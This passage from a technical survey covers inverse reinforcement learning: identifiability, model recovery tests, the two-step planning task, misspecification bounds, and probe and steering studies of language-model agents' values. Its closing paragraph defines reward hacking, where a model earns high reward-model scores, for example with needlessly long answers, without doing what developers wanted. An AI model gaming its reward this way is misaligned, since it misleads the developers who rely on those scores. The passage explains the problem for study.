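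Each of these methods assumes that the reward function stays fixed while something else changes. When the exit from X is blocked, for instance, the observer assumes that trying to leave is still as rewarding as leaving was. As Section 3 showed, that assumption fails if the tilted rewards belong to transitions instead of actions. The agent would then choose at random in the blocked state, and the observer would wrongly conclude that it had been indifferent before. Potential shaping of such rewards doesn't affect behaviour on any map, so it can't make a prediction about a new map wrong. It matters only to someone who wants to know the rewards themselves or what the agent would do with another discount factor.

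Preferences can also change for reasons unrelated to the experiment. A person may be hungry in one session and not in the next, and two doctors may differ in their aims as well as in their patience. Sometimes no single reward function then fits all the policies, and the observer notices. But if there are about as many unknowns as equations, a good fit is only weak evidence that nothing changed.

The agent also has to understand each environment. An agent that hasn't noticed the blocked exit still chooses at random, which again looks like indifference. The problem is worse because good behaviour in a familiar environment doesn't show what an agent expects in a changed one (Bellot and colleagues, Section 6). The observer can let the agent explore before recording its choices, or test its beliefs by offering it bets. Doing this for each of 26 environments takes much longer than recording the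 choices alone.

Finally, the agent must not be acting for the observer's benefit. Suppose the walker can stay put at a value of 0, and goal A, worth 10, is six steps away at a cost of 2 per step. The walker would normally stay put. If it walks to A to show the observer that it likes A, the observer will conclude that A is worth at least 12. The people in Amin and colleagues' repeated tasks have a reason to exaggerate like this, because their demonstrations teach a helper how to behave later. A proof that assumes optimal demonstrations doesn't cover people who do so.

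Helpful demonstrations can be an advantage if the learner expects them. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and a learner act in the same environment, and the person can choose actions that resolve the learner's uncertainty. The learner then needs to model the person's behaviour as teaching instead of ordinary planning. Amin and colleagues note that this work considers only a single environment, so the reward function still isn't identifiable.

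### Choosing among the rewards that remain

Often, more than one reward function still fits the agent's behaviour after the observer has used every available environment. Most methods then pick one of these and treat it as the true one. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead propose choosing an answer based on the decision to be made. For each possible answer, the observer works out the largest loss it could lead to under any remaining reward function, then chooses the answer for which this loss is smallest.

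Suppose an observer knows only that the walker's critical detour is between 2 and 4 steps, and must decide whether to take the walker to A or B when the detour to A is 3 steps. The two choices differ in value by less than the penalty for one step, so a wrong decision does little harm. Skalse and Abate's test from Section 1 checks only whether all the remaining reward functions lead to the same answer, and here they don't. Lazzati and Metelli add a measure of how much the disagreement matters.

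In an example of the method, Alice drives on a three-lane road and values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The observer doesn't know these numbers and wants to estimate how much better it is for her to keep steering right than to keep steering left. After six pieces of evidence (demonstrations and comparisons), the advantage of steering right ranges from −0.62 to 1.02 across the reward functions that are still possible. The safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward function in the set could be wrong by twice as much, 1.64. The true advantage is 0.39.

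Since the range includes zero, the evidence doesn't show whether Alice prefers to steer right or left, and the observer should collect more before relying on either answer. A method that returned a single fitted reward function would not have revealed this uncertainty.

The guarantee holds only if the true reward function is in the set, so a wrong behavioural model can invalidate it. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm accepts demonstrations that fall short of the best policy by up to a stated amount, which keeps more reward functions in the set and widens the range. Guarding against the worst case can also be too cautious if the extreme reward functions are implausible. An observer with a prior over the set might prefer to minimise the average loss, but the behaviour doesn't supply that prior.

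The safest estimate may even be one that the observer knows to be false. In Section 4, an agent's response to a change in its prospects fitted a discount factor of 0.2 or 0.8, but no value between them. An observer who must name one number and wants to minimise the largest possible error should choose 0.5, which is off by 0.3 in either case, even though the agent's behaviour rules it out.

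## Testing an inferred constant against other explanations

Fitting a model to behaviour always produces numbers, even when nothing in the agent corresponds to them. In Section 5, for example, an observer could calculate a look cost for a searcher that had a fixed standard and no look cost. The walker's critical detour of 3.5 steps is open to the same doubt. We have treated it as the ratio of a value difference of 7 to a step cost of 2, but a walker with no step cost could switch goals at the same point.

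An observer can check a fitted constant in several ways. The checks that need only simulations are a sensible place to start, because they show whether the planned observations could settle the question.

### Recovering known parameters

In a parameter recovery test, the observer simulates agents with known parameters, fits the model to their choices and compares the estimates with the known values. The simulated agents should face the same situations as the real one and make the same number of choices.

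Before collecting any data, the observer can use simulations to find out how precisely a planned set of choices would estimate the critical detour. Suppose the observer plans to watch 200 choices by the softmax walker from Section 2, with 50 at each detour from 2 to 5 steps. The estimate would have a standard error of about 0.16 steps. If the walker made all 200 choices at detours of 0 and 1, where it nearly always picks A, the standard error would be about 2 steps.

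The test also exposes parameters that no amount of data would identify. If the model has separate parameters for the value difference, the step cost and $\beta$, the fit will return different values from different starting points, although the critical detour will always come out near 3.5. Cao and colleagues' experiment with random rewards (Section 3) and the simulation that failed to recover drivers' attention to parked cars (Section 7) were both tests of this kind.

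Passing the test shows that the method would find the constant if the agent worked as the model assumes. It gives no evidence that the agent does work that way, since the observer built that assumption into the simulations.

### Recovering the right model

Model recovery extends the test to rival explanations. The observer simulates an agent for each explanation, fits every model to every set of simulated choices, and checks whether the model that generated each set fits it best.

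The result for the walker is discouraging. Section 4 described a discounting walker with goals worth 10 and 5, $\gamma = 0.82$, $\beta = 1$ and goal B one step away. The table compares it with the softmax walker that has a step cost.

| Detour to A (steps) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting walker picks A | 98% | 93% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Step-cost walker picks A | 97% | 92% | 82% | 62% | 38% |

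A step-cost model fitted to the discounting walker gives a critical detour of 3.5 and a drop in the log-odds of 1.0 per step, the same constants as for a walker that has a real step cost. The observer would need about 450 choices at each detour, more than 2,000 in all, before the data favoured discounting by 20 to 1 on average. A fair comparison would need somewhat more choices, because the discounting model has an extra parameter.

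If model recovery fails, a model's having the best fit to the real agent is only weak evidence for it. Successful recovery lets the observer use fit to choose among the listed models, but one of them will fit best even if the agent works in some other way.

### Situations where the explanations disagree

Choosing situations where the explanations predict different behaviour helps more than collecting thousands of similar choices. In Section 4, making both routes five steps longer changed the discounting walker's choices but not the step-cost walker's. At a detour of 2, with half the choices on short routes and half on long ones, about 160 choices would favour discounting over a step cost by 20 to 1.

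The next table lists six explanations for a walker that never makes mistakes and goes to A when the detour is 3 steps but to B when it is 4. A and B are in opposite directions, and B is one step away.

| Explanation | Why the walker switches | Test | Step-cost walker | Walker in this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step cost | A is worth 7 more than B, and each step costs 2 | – | – | – |
| Discounting | A is worth twice as much as B, and γ = 0.82 | Offer two paths to one goal: one takes 4 steps, the other 1 or 9 with equal probability | Takes the 4-step path | Takes the uncertain path |
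| Expected termination | A is worth twice as much as B, and the walker expects an 18% risk per step that the walk ends | Convince the walker that the walk won't end early | Switches at the same point as before | Goes to A at any detour |
| Limited planning depth | The walker prefers A but looks only 4 steps ahead | At a detour of 3, move both goals one step farther away | Still goes to A | Goes to B |
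| Fixed rule | The walker refuses detours above 3 steps | At a detour of 5, halve the effort of each step | Goes to A | Goes to B |
| Habit | The walker repeats what has paid best from each square | Show the walker, away from the grid, that A is now empty | Goes to B at once | Keeps going to A at first |

Each test separates one rival from the step cost, but not necessarily from the other rivals. For example, a walker that expects the walk to end early takes the uncertain path, as an impatient walker does, so an observer who ran only that test could mistake the first for the second. More than one explanation can also be true at once, as with the walker in Section 4 that both discounted and had a step cost. The list of rivals is also incomplete. It omits risk-seeking, which would lead a walker with a step cost to take the uncertain path too.

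### Predicting choices left out of the fit

The observer can also fit the model to some of the choices and test how well it predicts the rest. This guards against models so flexible that they fit chance patterns in the data.

How much a test on left-out choices adds depends on which choices the observer leaves out. If the observer leaves out a random tenth of the discounting walker's choices at detours of 0 to 4, the step-cost model will predict them almost as well as the true model. If the observer instead leaves out all the choices with long routes, the step-cost model will predict that the walker picks A 82% of the time at a detour of 2, when it does so 63% of the time. Leaving out a whole kind of situation is therefore a much harder test than leaving out random choices. Even then, a model's success doesn't count against other models that make the same prediction.

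### Changing one constant at a time

If the step cost is real, an observer should be able to change it without changing anything else. With $\beta = 0.5$, the softmax walker's log-odds of choosing A are 3.5 minus the detour, so they drop by 1 for each extra step. Firmer ground that halves the effort of each step should cut that drop to 0.5 and leave the 3.5 unchanged, which moves the critical detour to 7. Making A worth 2 more should raise the 3.5 to 4.5 and leave the drop at 1. If firmer ground halved both the 3.5 and the drop, it would only have made the walker less consistent, like the fog in Section 2.

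Psychologists use a test of this kind, called outcome devaluation, to tell planning from habit. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the procedure. An animal learns to press two levers, each of which delivers a different food. The experimenter then makes one food unappealing away from the levers, for example by pairing it with illness, and offers the levers again without delivering any food. An animal that plans avoids the lever for the food it now dislikes, while one that acts from habit treats both levers alike, because pressing either has only ever led to something good.

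A successful prediction of this kind is stronger evidence than a good fit, because a rival explanation must also account for why one number changed and the others didn't. But the observer must be sure that the change to the environment had only its intended effect. If the firmer ground also let the walker move faster, the discounting walker would accept longer detours too.

### Comparing tasks

A constant that belongs to the agent should reappear in other tasks. Suppose the walker collects coins and its behaviour implies that it values avoiding a step at 2 coins. In another maze, with goals worth 12 and 8 coins, it should switch from the larger goal to the smaller one at a detour of 2 steps. If it again switches between 3 and 4 steps, a fixed rule about detour length looks more likely.

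Disagreement between tasks is harder to interpret. Eluchans and colleagues' volunteers planned further ahead in harder puzzles, but that doesn't make the depth measured in easy puzzles wrong. Agreement can also mislead if the observer left the same factor out of both models. A walker that expects both mazes to close early, at the same rate, will seem to have the same discount factor in each, although neither estimate measures its patience.

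### The two-step task

The two-step task, a laboratory test, shows how hard it is to rule out other explanations even with an experiment designed to do so. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues developed it to separate planning from habit, and many studies have since used it with people.

On each trial, a person first chooses left or right. Left leads to a green screen 70% of the time and a yellow one 30%, and right does the reverse. Each screen offers two further options, each with a probability of reward that drifts between 25% and 75%. A "model-based" planner uses a model of where each action leads. A "model-free" learner only tracks how much reward each action has brought, and researchers commonly treat its behaviour as habit.

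The model-free learner and the planner differ most after a reward that follows a rare transition. Suppose both start by valuing everything at 0.5, go left, reach the yellow screen by the rare transition and win. The model-free learner raises its estimate for going left to 0.75, while the planner raises its estimate for the option it chose on the yellow screen to 0.75. Going right leads to that screen 70% of the time and going left 30%, so the planner now values going right at $0.7 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.675$ and going left at 0.575. If both agents choose by softmax with $\beta = 5$, the model-free learner goes left again 78% of the time and the planner only 38%.

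Planning should produce an interaction between reward and transition type. A reward makes a planner more likely to repeat its first choice after a common transition and less likely to repeat it after a rare one. A reward makes a model-free learner more likely to repeat its first choice after either transition. People usually show a mixture of the two patterns.

### Strategies that imitate planning

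Akam, Costa and Dayan simulated several kinds of agent on the task and found that planning barely helps. With the best possible settings, the planner won 55.7% of trials and the model-free learner 55.8%, while choosing at random at both steps won 50%. People who know how the task works plan anyway, but animals tend to use an easier strategy. Akam and colleagues therefore studied a version in which planning helps more. Common transitions happen 80% of the time, and each screen has a single option. One screen gives a reward with probability 80% and the other with probability 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. In this version, the planner won 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner 59.4%.

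In this version, the model-free learner also produced the signature of planning, even though it ignored transitions, because the events of a trial are related to what the learner already preferred. The table shows how often each first choice leads to a reward when green is currently the better screen.

| First choice | Reward after a common transition | Reward after a rare transition |
|---|---|---|
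| Left (the better choice) | 64% | 4% |
| Right (the worse choice) | 16% | 16% |

When a reward follows a common transition, the learner has usually made the better choice. It tends to favour that choice strongly already, so it repeats it. When a reward follows a rare transition, the learner has more often made the worse choice, which it tends to do when its preference is weak or by mistake, so it is less likely to repeat that choice. An analyst who only compares each trial with the next will mistake these earlier preferences for a response to the transition.

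Akam and colleagues confirmed that a correction from earlier work solves this problem. The correction adds a term to the regression for whether the person's first choice was the better one. Adding it removed the false signature from the model-free learner's results and reduced the planner's genuine signature by about a third.

Two other strategies pass even the corrected test. One is to use the last result as a cue. The agent learns by trial and error to go left after winning on green or losing on yellow, and to go right otherwise. Once it has learned this rule, it no longer needs to evaluate anything. An analyst can detect this strategy by checking the effect of earlier trials, because only the last trial affects the agent's choice, whereas a planner is also influenced by earlier trials, to a gradually decreasing degree.

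The other strategy, which Akam and colleagues call latent-state, is to keep a running estimate of which screen is better and have a fixed response to each possibility. An agent that starts undecided and then wins on yellow puts the probability that yellow is better at 80%, so it usually goes right. Its memory of past trials fades gradually, like a planner's, and it wins about as often, but it never works out where an action would lead. Whether this counts as planning depends partly on the definition, since an estimate of which screen is better is itself a simple model of the world. Akam and colleagues suggest treating model-based and model-free behaviour as ends of a spectrum.

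Akam and colleagues also ran a model recovery test with five kinds of agent, and the true model fitted each agent's choices best. But the difference between the planner and the latent-state agent was small even with ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials for each agent. People typically complete about 200 trials, and may mix strategies. Akam and colleagues don't think this undermines most of the published work with people, who know the structure of the task and have little time to discover shortcuts. They are more worried about animals, which train for much longer.

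### Changes to the task

Akam and colleagues propose reversing the transitions from time to time, so that going left starts to lead mostly to yellow. A planner that keeps track of the transitions can adjust easily. The rule "go left after winning on green" fails whenever the transitions are reversed. To do well without planning, an agent would need a separate response to each combination of which screen gives more reward and which action leads there.

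Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, discuss Dezfouli and Balleine's argument that planning can also be mistaken for habit. Suppose a person plans by choosing whole sequences, such as "left, then left", and carries them out whatever screen appears. If the sequence wins after a rare transition, the person learns that it leads to a win and becomes more likely to start with left again, as a model-free learner would.

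The imitation works because the original task has only two outcomes, winning and not winning, so a person can remember that a sequence won and forget which screen it passed through. Morris and Cushman replaced these outcomes with scores from −5 to 5. To treat each score as a separate outcome, a person would have to keep track of 44 probabilities. Remembering the score from each option on each screen is easier. Someone who plans in sequences then knows that the good score came from an option on the yellow screen, and that starting with right is the better way to reach it. In two experiments with the new task, people showed signs of both model-free learning and planned sequences. This conclusion assumes that people represented the new task in the easier way.

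### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Most of these checks compare explanations the observer has already thought of. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask more generally how wrong the inferred reward function can be if the behavioural model is slightly wrong. They measure the error by how differently the inferred and true reward functions rank policies, on Section 3's scale from 0 to 1.

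Assuming the wrong inverse temperature $\beta$ does no harm by this measure, because it multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same positive number (Section 2), which doesn't change the ranking of policies. The same is true of the entropy weight $\alpha$. Skalse and Abate proved both results in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

These are the only errors that the two softmax models tolerate if the observer wants the exact ranking of all policies, but an observer who needs only the best policies can be wrong about much more. Skalse and Abate show that someone who assumes Boltzmann rationality will still find the best policies as long as the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. A walker with lapses of attention meets this condition, but an entropy-regularised walker may not, because it can favour an inferior action that keeps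 more options open. Assuming exact optimality is not robust to any error.

This result does not contradict Section 2, where ignoring lapses led an observer to expect the wrong choice. The theorem assumes the observer knows the policy in every state and can give each action its own reward, whereas the observer in Section 2 had seen the walker at only two detours.

### Why a small error can distort the reward

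Errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate prove that, however small the error, the inferred reward function can be about 0.5 away from the true one, a distance at which the two are nearly unrelated. For the discount factor, this holds as long as the agent's actions sometimes affect where it goes next.

For example, suppose the agent with states X and Y chooses at random because it is indifferent. Its discount factor is 0.5, but the observer assumes 0.51. As in Section 3, the observer can give X any value $x$, set the value of Y to 0 and find rewards that fit. These rewards include a penalty of $0.51x$ for each move that ends in X, to cancel the value of being there next. With the true discount factor, being in X next is worth only $0.5x$, so the penalty is too large by $0.01x$.

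If $x = 4$, the excess is 0.04. Someone who combined the inferred rewards with the true discount factor would expect the agent to choose Y 51% of the time, which is nearly right. If $x = 1{,}000$, the excess is 10, and they would expect it to choose Y almost every time. Both values of $x$ fit the original behaviour perfectly, so the observer can't use that behaviour to rule out the larger one.

An error in the transition probabilities works in a similar way. If the observer thinks that the step on ice from Section 3 leads to each of two squares half the time, rewards of 1,000 for one square and −996 for the other fit the behaviour as well as a reward of 2 for both. If the walker really lands on the first square 51% of the time, the unequal rewards give the step an average reward of about 22 instead of 2.

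A small error in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred ranking of two goals. A walker that values A at 0.01 more than B behaves almost exactly like one that values A at 0.01 less. Skalse and Abate concede that nearly indifferent agents like these are probably rare. Requiring the rewards to have some minimum size doesn't solve the problem, because adding a large potential makes the rewards larger without strengthening the preference.

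All these results describe the worst case, and they depend on allowing extreme reward functions. In the Section 4 example, where the observer assumed that staying had zero reward, changing the assumed discount factor from 0.5 to 0.51 moves the inferred reward for leaving X only from 3.81 to 3.87. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the reward functions may help, provided the true one is still among them. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but more accurate models reduced those errors. So a nearly correct model can be useful in practice, although it isn't guaranteed to be.

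### Prediction and explanation

For some purposes, such as getting a robot to copy a skill, a model only has to predict behaviour, so it doesn't matter whether its constants correspond to anything in the agent.

A wrong constant can even work better than the true one. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an exactly optimal expert with discount factor $\gamma_0$ and an observer who fits its behaviour with a lower one, $\hat\gamma$. They judge the resulting policy by the expert's own rewards and discount factor, and prove that, with high probability, it falls short of the expert's policy by at most

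$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\,e \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}\,R_{\max},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $e$ measures the uncertainty due to limited data. The first term grows with $\hat\gamma$, because a more far-sighted model can produce more different policies and so overfits more easily. The second is the loss from planning with too low a discount factor.

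If $R_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma_0 = 0.9$ and $e = 0.1$, the limit on the loss is 20 with the true discount factor but 8.8 with $\hat\gamma = 0.5$. With about 100 times as much data, $e$ falls to 0.01 and the true discount factor has the lower limit, 2 compared with 8.1. The actual losses may be much smaller than these limits, and the limit of 20 is useless because no policy can lose more than 10. But Xu and colleagues found in four simulated tasks that a lower discount factor often worked better when data were scarce. They suggest choosing it by how well the model predicts expert choices left out of the fit. An observer who does this may get a better policy, but shouldn't interpret the chosen number as the expert's patience.

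But predicting behaviour in new situations depends on the mechanism. A step-cost model predicts the discounting walker almost perfectly until the routes get longer. A planner and a latent-state agent look nearly the same until going left starts to lead to yellow. An observer can also predict most of an agent's moves and still be badly wrong about what it wants. If the walker takes 19 steps east and one step north to reach A, an observer who thinks it likes walking east will predict 95% of its moves. If A is then moved to the west, that observer will get nearly all of its moves wrong.

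Identifying the right mechanism matters more when new situations differ more from those already observed. A navigation app that serves the same commuters on the same roads can do well with a model that is wrong about why they choose their routes, but that model may fail when a new bridge opens. The mechanism can also change over time. Akam and colleagues note that animals often respond to outcome devaluation early in training but can stop responding after long practice, so a model that correctly treats an animal as a planner in its first week may be wrong a month later.

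## Inferring the values of language model agents

A language model acting as an agent reads a description of its situation, writes out its reasoning and then names an action. An observer can record its moves, as with any other agent, but can also read the reasoning and record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. This evidence might settle questions that behaviour alone cannot, such as whether a wrong turn came from a false belief or an unexpected preference. Researchers have tried this approach on small grids, where they know the best move from every square.

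### Scoring moves against the shortest path

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights, on grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The prompt showed the whole grid as text and asked the model to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. The model's score was the share of its moves that lay on a shortest route, as found by a search algorithm. The score fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and it was also lower on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

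A low score can mean that the model navigates badly or that it has another aim. To look for other aims, Arghal and colleagues added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves took it towards the key.

An observer who assumed that the model's beliefs were correct would conclude that it likes keys. But the prompt still explained that keys open doors, so the model may have wanted only the goal and wrongly thought it needed the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. All three explanations predict detours towards the key.

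In a further test, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key in 67% of runs. If it would otherwise have taken each path equally often, the key's reward under softmax choice would be $0.7/\beta$. Arghal and colleagues also ran matching grids without the key, but they don't report how often the model took the same path there, so some of the preference may be for the path itself.

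### Comparing moves with a decoded map

A move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on the model's representation of the grid. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts from the activations what each square contains. Using activations from just before the reasoning began, the probe classified about 70% to 75% of squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their true positions. Arghal and colleagues then worked out the shortest routes on this decoded map.

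On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many errors came from an imprecise map and not from a failure to pursue the goal. However, some of this agreement would arise by chance. On an open grid, two of the four moves often lie on a shortest route, so nearly half of the errors would be right even on a map with the goal in a random place. On the most maze-like grids, where usually only one move is right, 37% of the wrong moves were right on the decoded map.

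The real grid also predicted the model's behaviour better than the decoded map did. About 87% of moves were optimal on the real grid, and 82.5% on the decoded map. We would expect the opposite if the model were following the decoded map, so the probe probably misses detail that the model uses. Considering up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal raised the decoded map's score above the real grid's, but this is only weak evidence that the model follows the decoded map, because each extra position can make more moves count as optimal.

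### Separating poor information from poor choices

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) decodes beliefs in a similar way and also infers values. Okcu and colleagues used the same model on a single nine-by-nine grid with a key and a locked door. A state consists of the model's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open, which gives 142 possible states. The data cover 200 walks with 3,194 decisions. For each decision, they recorded the action the model chose after reasoning and the action it gave when forced to answer immediately.

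Separate probes for position, key and door together give a probability for every state. Okcu and colleagues assign each state a number $g(s)$, a weighted sum of the activations recorded in that state. They assume that the model chooses each action $a$ by softmax over the values $g(s_a)$ of the states the actions lead to, with the softmax parameter $\beta$ fixed at 1. They call the method one-step IRL because it compares only the next states. It doesn't separate immediate from future reward, so a square can have a high $g$ because its immediate reward is high or because it is on the way to the goal.

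Okcu and colleagues then ask how much value the chosen action $a$ gives up, compared with the best action in each state the model might be in. They average this regret over the decoded belief and split it into two parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{belief-action gap} &= \max_{a'} E[g(s_{a'})] - E[g(s_a)],\\
\text{value of information} &= E\big[\max_{a'} g(s_{a'})\big] - \max_{a'} E[g(s_{a'})].
\end{aligned}$$

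Suppose the decoded belief gives equal probability to two squares. From the first, going left leads to a state worth 4 and going right leads to a state worth 1. From the second, left leads to 2 and right to 3. The model goes right, which is worth 2 on average, while left is worth 3, so the belief-action gap is 1. A model that knew its position could get 4 or 3, an average of 3.5, so the value of information is 0.5 and the total regret is 1.5.

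The table gives averages for all decisions and for the 762 decisions in states that Okcu and colleagues left out when training the probes.

| | All, before reasoning | All, after reasoning | Left-out states, before | Left-out states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
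| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

The belief-action gap shrinks after reasoning even though the decoded belief becomes vaguer. The probe found the model's exact square 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs and values without making its beliefs about its location more precise.

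A vaguer belief can shrink the gap even when the action and the values stay the same. If the decoded belief in the example had put all its weight on the first square, going right would have had a gap of 3 and a value of information of 0. Spreading the belief over both squares lowers the gap to 1 and raises the value of information to 0.5. The table shows the same pattern. Okcu and colleagues also looked at only the decisions for which every probe was correct. The gap still fell in those decisions, but the belief also became vaguer.

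The vagueness may come from the probe rather than the model, which has the whole grid in its prompt. In 15 states, Okcu and colleagues asked the model directly which neighbouring squares were blocked, and it was right every time. The probes were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction. Okcu and colleagues note that asking requires a separate run of the model and may reveal information it didn't use when choosing its move.

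The sizes of the gaps before and after reasoning are also hard to compare, because Okcu and colleagues fitted separate values to the two sets of choices. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, more consistent choices produce larger inferred values (the scale problem from Section 2). They found the same pattern with other settings of $\beta$, but changing $\beta$ rescales both sets of values together, so it doesn't test whether their scales differ. The share of regret that comes from the gap doesn't depend on the scale, and it falls from 69% to 46%, so a difference in scale can't fully explain the pattern.

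### How much the inferred values explain

Okcu and colleagues interpret $g(s)$ as the model's inferred "subjective value" of a state. In states left out of the fit, these values predict 29.2% of the actions the model chose without reasoning and 45.2% of those it chose after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among four actions. Without reasoning, the model also favoured some actions regardless of its position, so always predicting the most common action would do better than 25% and might well beat the inferred values. The 29.2% figure is therefore very weak evidence that the model prefers some states to others.

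The second figure suggests that the values capture something, but they still miss more than half of the actions. A good fit to the other states would not make up for this, because with 8,640 activation numbers per state and only 142 states, a weighted sum can fit almost any set of values. Even the test on left-out states was fairly easy, because a square next to a left-out one usually borders other squares that were part of the fit.

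No method could have predicted every action, since the model's choices were partly random and some states have two equally good moves. But a control experiment suggests that this isn't the main problem. On a different grid with four rooms, Okcu and colleagues used the same activations to fit values first to the model's own actions and then to the moves of a perfect planner. Accuracy on new data was 45.4% for the model's actions and 96.0% for the planner's moves. The activations therefore contain enough information to rank the moves correctly, even though the model often doesn't choose the best one.

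Okcu and colleagues see this as information that doesn't reliably reach the model's actions. Another possibility is that the model doesn't choose by comparing the values of neighbouring states. The planner does, so the method was bound to suit it better. If the behavioural model is wrong for gpt-oss-20b, then $g$ summarises its moves but doesn't correspond to anything it values. A large belief-action gap may therefore show either that the model ignored its values or that the inferred values are wrong.

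The results show that after reasoning, the model's moves favour some states over others in a partly predictable way. They don't show how much it values the key or the goal, and Okcu and colleagues say that they have not recovered the model's true value function.

### Changing the reasoning

An observer can use the model's written reasoning to follow its decision as it forms. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points in 1,276 decisions and made the model choose immediately. The preferred action changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the text. In a smaller sample, they also asked the model about its surroundings as it reasoned. Only 14 of 682 changes in preferred action coincided with a change in whether one of its answers was correct. Most changes in preferred action therefore had no visible connection to a corrected belief, at least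 about the few facts they asked about.

To test whether the reasoning text affects the action, they gave the model the prompt from one decision and part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different action. The model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action from the decision that supplied the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action from the decision that supplied the prompt. They also inserted a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that choice every time when its confidence in the action it would otherwise have chosen was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that confidence was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed its choice in under 10% of cases.

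So the reasoning text influences the action. But the model often followed reasoning copied from a different situation, so the text is a poor guide to any stable values. A sentence that names the correct move may also work simply as an instruction. Researchers could learn more about what the model values by changing one stated reason, such as the length of a route, and checking whether the choice changes by the right amount.

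Timing is another reason for caution. In the 753 decisions where the text clearly announced an action, the forced choices had nearly always settled on that action earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words). An observer who reads only the announcement and the reasons just before it may be reading a justification for a choice the model had already made.

### Changing the activations

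Editing the activations had much less effect. A probe on the last few tokens of reasoning could predict fairly well how decided the model was. But when Okcu and colleagues added a direction associated with another action to the activations at those tokens, the model switched to that action in 3.6% of cases, no better than with a random direction of the same size. Replacing all the activations for up to 12 tokens with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases.

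These failures don't show that the model ignores the information, which may also exist elsewhere in the network. Arghal and colleagues copied activations from a grid with a different goal or starting position. Doing this at a single layer never changed the action in 456 attempts, but replacing all the layers at once always did. Also, Okcu and colleagues' probe measured how decided the model was rather than which action it preferred, so it was an imperfect guide to where an edit should go.

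### Decoded values and the values an agent acts on

Researchers can also probe for action values directly. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b and two Qwen models on five-by-five grids where the model saw only the neighbouring squares and remembered what it had seen. They trained a linear probe to predict, for each move, the remaining distance to the goal on the part of the map known so far. In 34% to 58% of states, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2% of states.

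Luo and colleagues describe this as a gap between the values a model represents and the actions it chooses. But they trained the probe on distances to a goal they had set. A model planning to avoid the goal would need the same distances, and a probe would decode them equally well. Decoding therefore shows that the model has the information needed to pursue the goal. It doesn't show that the model values reaching it, because it doesn't rule out the reversed planner from Section 7, which minimises the opposite rewards.

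To show that a decoded quantity affects an agent's choices, the observer has to change it and see whether the choices change. When Luo and colleagues shifted the activations along the probe's direction, the effects were small and inconsistent. They got better results with a direction learned from how activations change when the available actions differ in value. On a simulated shopping site, steering with this method raised the larger Qwen model's average reward from 0.358 to 0.452.

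*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with choices that involve pain and pleasure. Steering along a direction that separated the two in the model's activations had only a modest effect on its choices, mostly when the steering was strong, while a direction chosen to affect the answer directly had a strong effect. Successful steering therefore doesn't prove that a direction represents a value, since an edit can control the answer without changing how much the model values anything.

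Evidence from removing activations is also inconclusive. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies neurons whose activity predicts reward and finds that switching off 1% of them in certain layers makes a model worse at mathematics, while switching off neurons picked by a probe unrelated to reward has no effect. This suggests that the reward-predicting neurons matter for mathematics, but the model could also have got worse because it lost something else it needed, and the paper calls the evidence preliminary.

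A stronger test would change one constant at a time, as in Section 9, but inside the model. An observer who had found where a model represents the value of a goal could raise that value and check whether the model's choices shift by the predicted amount. None of these experiments does this, so for now activations can suggest which explanation to test and show that a model has certain information, but they can't replace behavioural tests. Even if the stronger test succeeded in one environment, it wouldn't show what the model expects in another (Section 6).

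### Inferring what fine-tuning rewarded

Observers have had more success with the narrower question of what reward would explain the change in a model's behaviour after fine-tuning. Developers often train a language model to get high scores from a reward model, which is trained to predict people's ratings, and add a penalty for departing from the original model. This can lead to reward hacking, where the language model gets high scores without doing what the developers wanted, for example by writing needlessly long answers.

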